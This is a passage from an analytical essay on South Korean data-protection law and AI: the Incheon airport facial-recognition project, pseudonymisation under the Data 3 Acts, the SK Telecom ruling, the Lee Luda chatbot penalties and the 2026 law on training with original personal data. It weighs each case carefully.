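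The best evidence for the groups' case comes from the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, the state body that ran the project. It valued the ministry's facial data at 500 billion to 1 trillion won. It also said the project would help companies avoid the cost of collecting faces with people's consent, which it put at 20,000 to 100,000 won per person. It expected the technology to spread to banking and shopping. A state project can lawfully benefit industry, but these statements make it hard to believe that the companies were only doing the ministry's immigration work.

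The Privacy Commission nevertheless sided with the ministries. It decided that the Immigration Act was a sufficient basis for the project. It fined the Ministry of Justice 1 million won (less than $1,000) for giving late notice that it had outsourced the processing, so it seems to have accepted that the companies were contractors. It was stricter about the airport cameras. The ministry could install them for crime prevention and safety, the commission said, but needed a separate legal basis to recognise faces or movements. It did not decide whether the ministry had broken the law, because the project had stopped before anyone used the footage. By the same reasoning, the police would also need a separate legal basis to use street cameras for face recognition.

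Legal scholars have not treated the commission's decision as final. *Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea*, by Lee, Kim and Park, examines whether the public benefit of such a system could justify violations of data protection and administrative law, and what safeguards it would need. Chang and colleagues rely partly on the EU's ban on live face recognition, but the ban gives them little support here because it covers only publicly accessible spaces, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act excludes border control areas from that category.

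### Five attempts at a remedy

The campaign against the project started within weeks of the disclosure. The Justice Minister had assured lawmakers that the project would not compromise people's personal data, but six rights groups called for it to stop, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups demand halt to South Korea facial recognition surveillance project*. The project ended in December 2021, as the groups had demanded, but finding out whose data the companies had used was much harder.

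About 20 Koreans and foreigners asked the Ministry of Justice whether their records were in the training data. The ministry refused to check, saying it could not identify people from facial data alone. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that it was building a system to identify people by their faces, especially if the files included passport numbers, as Chang and colleagues say. Through disclosure requests, the groups learned that the data covered journeys from August 2010 or earlier to October 2021.

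On 27 January 2022 Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, MINBYUN and PSPD asked the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, to investigate how the ministries had planned and run the project. The board closed the case, citing insufficient grounds. In March the ministry destroyed the facial data. The people whose requests the ministry had refused had also taken their case to a mediation committee for personal data disputes, which dismissed it because the data no longer existed.

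The ministry destroyed the data, and with it the evidence, before the applicants had an answer, and the companies kept what they had gained from it. Chang Yeo-kyung says the companies obtained intellectual property rights and advertised exports of the technology to the United States. Destroying the data was not wrong in itself, and the groups had cited with approval cases where foreign regulators ordered companies to destroy data they had collected illegally.

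The applicants filed two complaints with the Constitutional Court, in December 2021 and July 2022, arguing that the project violated their privacy and their right to control their personal information. On 26 February 2026 the court unanimously dismissed the complaints without ruling on whether the project was constitutional. It held that the applicants no longer had an interest to protect, since the project was over and the data had been destroyed. It also found no concrete risk that the project would be repeated, because the Justice Minister had told the court there were no plans for a similar one.

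Chang Yeo-kyung sees the dismissal as a sign that even judges can be captured by the belief that technology brings progress. The court's reported reasons don't support this, because they are procedural and include no approval of the project or of the ministries' reading of the Immigration Act. Chang also says that the applicants had to prove that the companies had used their data, which only the state could confirm. This was an obstacle to any remedy, but it is not the reason the court reportedly gave. It is more worrying that the ministry could end a case about its own conduct by stopping the project and deleting the files after the companies had trained their software.

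The disclosures show the scale of the airport project, its commercial purpose and the legal basis the ministries claimed for it. They don't show that it harmed any particular traveller, because nobody outside the government could find out whose face was in the data. Chang says the developers tested error rates by nationality and physical characteristics, but the accounts of the ministries' disclosures don't include the results. Chang and colleagues' description of the police plans doesn't include error rates for the Anyang trial either.

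Mistakes are easier to find when a system produces results that people can check. In 2023 the police fined a taxi driver for driving at 142 km/h in a car that could not go faster than 110. Journalists discovered that the automatic equipment, which had been in use for two years, had measured a vehicle in the next lane.

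## What regulators and courts decided about personal data and AI

The airport case ended without a ruling on whether the state had broken the law, but two disputes with private companies led to decisions. The Privacy Commission penalised a chatbot developer for training on private messages, and the Supreme Court ruled on whether phone customers can keep their records out of research data. Under these decisions, the law by 2025 was roughly that companies could not train AI on people's private messages without valid consent, but could often use records after removing names and other identifying details. In August 2026 the National Assembly relaxed the consent requirement.

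### The Data 3 Acts

On 9 January 2020 the Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act, the Credit Information Act and the law on information and communications networks. The three became known as the Data 3 Acts. *Data 3 Act*, an editorial in Asia Economy, took the name as a sign that people now saw personal information as a resource for the big data industry.

The important change for AI was Article 28-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act. It lets an organisation use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. To pseudonymise a record, the organisation deletes or replaces parts of it so that nobody can identify the person without additional information.

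Jinbonet and its allies objected that "scientific research" would cover commercial AI development. The definition in the *Personal Information Protection Act* supports their objection. In KLRI's translation, it includes "technological development and demonstration" and "privately funded research", so a company that uses its customers' records to improve a product can plausibly call this research. Jinbonet had made a related argument in 2016, when it opposed a bill on regional industries with PSPD and another civic group, the Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice. In their opinion on the bill, the three groups argued that "de-identified" data was not anonymous, and that letting companies use it without consent would sacrifice people's control over their information to business interests. They also warned that "providing" data to others now included selling it.

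Supporters of the 2020 amendments expected larger and more accurate datasets to improve AI, especially in precision medicine and financial technology, according to Hwang's *Passage of the Three Data Laws*. But when the government drafted the detailed rules that year, industry complained that they were too strict. "If that's the case, why revise the law?" asked one critic in Jo's *Data 3 Laws Hindered by Enforcement Decree*. By contrast, Human Rights Commission chair Choi Young-ae had said days after the vote that the Assembly had not sufficiently discussed protecting human rights, according to Jeong's *Choi Young-ae, Human Rights Commissioner, "Concerns Over Personal Data Misuse"*.

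How much the loss of consent matters depends partly on how well pseudonymisation hides people. Suppose a phone company replaces a customer's name and number with the code K-704, but keeps the year of birth, the home district, the district where the phone is during working hours and the kinds of businesses the customer calls. A colleague of the customer already knows the first three facts. If only one row in the file matches them, the colleague can identify the customer and see that they call a cancer clinic every week.

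The company could keep only the decade of birth and the city, so that hundreds of rows match, but this would make the file less useful for research. A proper review before release should catch a row as exposed as K-704. Checking a file against everything an outsider might know is much harder, so Korean law also bans re-identification, with no exceptions (Open Net, 2025). The ban makes the colleague's search illegal, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who looks up a row and tells nobody.

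### Five subscribers against SK Telecom

In October 2020 Jinbonet, PSPD, MINBYUN and Seoul YMCA asked SK Telecom, a mobile operator, whether it was pseudonymising its customers' data, and demanded that it stop. The company refused, replying that people had only limited rights to see data or stop its use after pseudonymisation, according to Kim Daehyun in *Court Rules "SKT to Stop Pseudonymizing Personal Data," Subscribers Win Lawsuit*. Five subscribers sued in February 2021 with the civic groups' support.

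Two articles of the Personal Information Protection Act seemed to conflict. Article 37 lets people tell an organisation to stop processing their data, but Article 28-7 removes this right for pseudonymised data. The subscribers wanted to use the right before the company pseudonymised their records, while the data still identified them.

The Seoul Central District Court ruled for the SK Telecom subscribers on 19 January 2023. It treated pseudonymising a record and using the result as separate acts, and held that Article 28-7 applied only to the second. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would have no way to control what happened to their pseudonymised data. The Seoul High Court agreed on 20 December 2023 but narrowed the order. The first court had barred SK Telecom from pseudonymising the subscribers' data for any purpose, while the High Court barred it only for the purposes in Article 28-2, Asia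 Economy reported in *Court Orders "SKT Must Stop Using Pseudonymization for Personal Data"*.

The legal scholar Kim Hyun-kyung replied in detail to the lower courts' reading in a 2024 paper on pseudonymisation and the right to stop processing. Kim thought it made no sense to allow companies to use pseudonymised data while letting people block the pseudonymisation needed to produce it. Kim compared this to ordering people to eat only boiled meat while forbidding them to use a pot. The right to stop processing is also unusually strong in Korea, since people need not give a reason and a company that continues processing despite a request risks criminal penalties.

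Kim is right that the two steps belong together. But the ruling would not have stopped SK Telecom from doing research, because it could still have pseudonymised the records of everyone who did not object. The harm to research would have depended on how many people objected and whether they differed from those who did not.

On 18 July 2025 the Supreme Court overturned the decision. Its ruling, *2024다210554 처리정지* (2025), gives three main reasons why pseudonymisation is not "processing" that a person can stop:

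- The Act defines "processing" and "pseudonymisation" separately.
- Pseudonymisation lowers the risk of identifying someone, whereas the forms of processing in the Act's definition can endanger a person's rights or privacy.
- The Assembly introduced the rules to encourage the use of data in new industries, including AI.

The first reason is not very strong, because the definition of processing also covers editing, destroying and "other similar" acts. Open Net calls the ruling illogical because pseudonymisation destroys part of a record. The court answered that destroying data means making further use of it impossible, which pseudonymisation does not do. This explains why pseudonymisation doesn't count as destroying data, but it hardly explains why it doesn't count as editing.

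The second reason is true if the alternative is to use the original record. But the subscribers didn't want SK Telecom to use their records for research at all, and for them pseudonymisation made a new use possible. IAPP's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* similarly describes pseudonymisation as the Korean system's legal condition for using data without consent.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Seoul High Court, which must follow the Supreme Court's interpretation. The 2025 ruling is the latest reported in the case, and it leaves the subscribers little chance of winning on this point.

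The Constitutional Court had already rejected a challenge to the new rules in October 2023. According to *Implications of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Legislation* (Takagi and Hyun, 2024), civic groups had argued that the rules violated people's right to control their own information, and the court's own research institute had suggested in 2021 that they might be unconstitutional. The court found that research and statistics had substantial public benefit and that the disadvantage to individuals was small, since the data did not identify them by itself and had only limited uses. It also held that a company could not answer requests about pseudonymised data without working out whose it was, which would undo the protection.

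That last argument is convincing for someone who asks to see a pseudonymised record, but it does not apply to the SK Telecom subscribers, who objected while the company still knew which records were theirs. *가명정보의 법적 쟁점과 법익 형량에 관한 검토* (2025), a law review article, argues that in balancing these interests the courts also paid too little attention to how imperfect pseudonymisation is and how broad the permitted purposes are.

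Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can object to the use of their data for research on grounds related to their own situation, unless a task in the public interest requires that use. Open Net wants Korea to restrict people's rights only when exercising them would interfere with the research. It has worked on a bill that would do this with Min Byoungdug, a Democratic Party lawmaker who also sponsored one of the AI data bills that Jinbonet opposed.

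### Lee Luda

In December 2020, the Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. About 750,000 people used it in the first two weeks. The company suspended it after about 20 days because people had complained about its use of private messages and its demeaning remarks about lesbians, disabled people and Black people.

Scatter Lab built the chatbot from KakaoTalk conversations it had collected through two other apps, Text At and Science of Love. A footnote to Chang Yeo-kyung's January 2026 interview summarises the violations. The company used the messages of about 600,000 people without permission, including about 100 million messages from women in their twenties, and did not delete or encrypt the personal details in them. It also collected data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without a guardian's consent. Because every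 conversation involves at least two people, many of the messages presumably came from people who had never used either app.

In April 2021 the Privacy Commission ordered Scatter Lab to correct its handling of personal data and imposed penalties totalling 103.3 million won (about $92,000). This was the first time the authorities had punished an AI company for careless use of personal data. In 2025, more than four years after the company's chatbot went offline, a court ordered Scatter Lab to compensate victims.

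Chang recalls that the Human Rights Commission rejected a complaint from Jinbonet's allies because Lee Luda was not a human being. Chang compares this to a consumer agency refusing to help with a faulty product because the product is not a person. The Institute for Digital Rights then pressed the commission to take a position on AI, which it did in its 2022 guidelines.

Data protection law already applied to Lee Luda, and the regulator enforced it within five months of the launch. The case differs from SK Telecom's because Scatter Lab had left personal details in the messages, which put it in a much weaker position than a company that pseudonymises its data first.

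### Public posts and original recordings

Many AI developers train their models on text and images from the open internet, which contain personal data that people published themselves. In a 2024 case, *2020다239045 손해배상(기)*, the Supreme Court considered a company that had collected such data and passed it on for profit. It required judges to weigh the person's interests against the public's right to know, free expression and the company's freedom to do business. Judges must consider, among other things, whether the person is a public figure, the audience the person originally had in mind, and how the company uses the data. The plaintiff lost. The case did not concern AI, but the same questions arise when a developer collects posts to train a model.

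The Privacy Commission's July 2024 guidance on such training treats a developer's "legitimate interest" as the main legal basis for using public data without consent. The developer must have a legitimate purpose, show that it needs the data, and ensure that its interest clearly outweighs people's rights. This gives companies more flexibility than asking everyone for consent, but they have to judge the balance themselves. A December 2025 study by KLRI, a state institute, still found demand for clear legal grounds for using personal data together with public data to develop AI.

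Industry also wanted to use data that people had not made public. It argued that masked video, voice recordings and images often make poor training material, as Shin & Kim explain. A self-driving car, for example, has to learn from people's posture, small movements and position relative to the things around them, according to ZDNet Korea's (2026) report on the amendment's passage. In early 2025, Min and the People Power Party's Koh Dongjin each proposed a bill to let developers use such data in its original form.

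MINBYUN's digital committee, the Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet and PSPD submitted a joint opinion against both bills on 24 April 2025. They argued that developing technology and improving its performance were such broad purposes that the bills would allow practically unlimited use of original data, and that the bills gave the people whose data would be used no rights or remedies. In January 2026 the Digital Justice Network and other organisations objected in a press briefing notice that the presidential AI council's draft action plan took this change for granted, for the benefit of particular AI companies. *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage* (Lee, 2026) reports that civic groups made a last attempt to stop the legislation in August.

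The Assembly passed a merged bill on 20 August 2026. 권 (Kwon Eun-gu, 2026), a patent attorney, writes in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* that a developer may use lawfully collected personal data if pseudymised or anonymous data would not be enough, the project serves a public or social need, stronger safeguards are in place and the Privacy Commission approves. Until the bill passed, companies could test some services with original recordings only under temporary exemptions. In May 2026, for instance, the government allowed a project to record unconscious trauma patients and ask for their consent afterwards. 권 thinks these projects clearly serve the public but points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers in the recordings never applied to take part.

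The new law takes effect on 9 March 2027. A draft decree of 23 November 2026 would require developers to appoint someone responsible for the data and delete it when they no longer need it, Segye Ilbo reported in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정*. For technologies with a high risk to privacy, developers would also have to assess the risks beforehand and strictly control access, the newspaper reported the next day.

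Given these conditions, "practically unlimited" would exaggerate what the final law allows. The coalition's complaint about rights is harder to dismiss, because the safeguards in the draft are mostly duties on developers. Chang goes further in the Heinrich Böll Foundation interview, saying that the change could amount to dismantling the core principles of data protection because it replaces a person's consent with a regulator's approval. Kyoungsic Min (2026), in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, also stresses how much now depends on the Privacy Commission. Both sides can cite the commission's record, since it punished Scatter Lab but accepted the Immigration Act as a sufficient basis for the airport project.

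### Whether an AI law would have helped

Existing rules already prohibited what Scatter Lab did with the messages, so the case does not show that Korea needed a new law to forbid it. It does show a weakness in enforcement. Chang says that when the Privacy Commission asked how many children under 14 were in the data, the company said it did not know and kept no records. Somebody evidently produced an estimate later, but the question would have been easier to answer under the coalition's proposal to make developers document and check their training data. Such a requirement might also have led Scatter Lab to notice the problem before the launch, though a company that ignored consent rules could have ignored this one too.

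The AI Basic Act would probably have changed little in the Lee Luda case. A chatbot for casual conversation is not on the Act's high-impact list, and the Act does not require developers of such chatbots to disclose their training data. At most, Scatter Lab would have had to tell users that Lee Luda was an AI, which it had already advertised. The authorities never decided whether the chatbot's demeaning remarks were unlawful. The Privacy Commission's penalties concerned personal data, and the Human Rights Commission rejected the complaint without examining it.

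The Supreme Court found that the Personal Information Protection Act gave SK Telecom subscribers no right to stop the company. It did not find that the company had evaded the Act. A stricter AI law would therefore have helped the subscribers only if it had also changed their rights under the Act.
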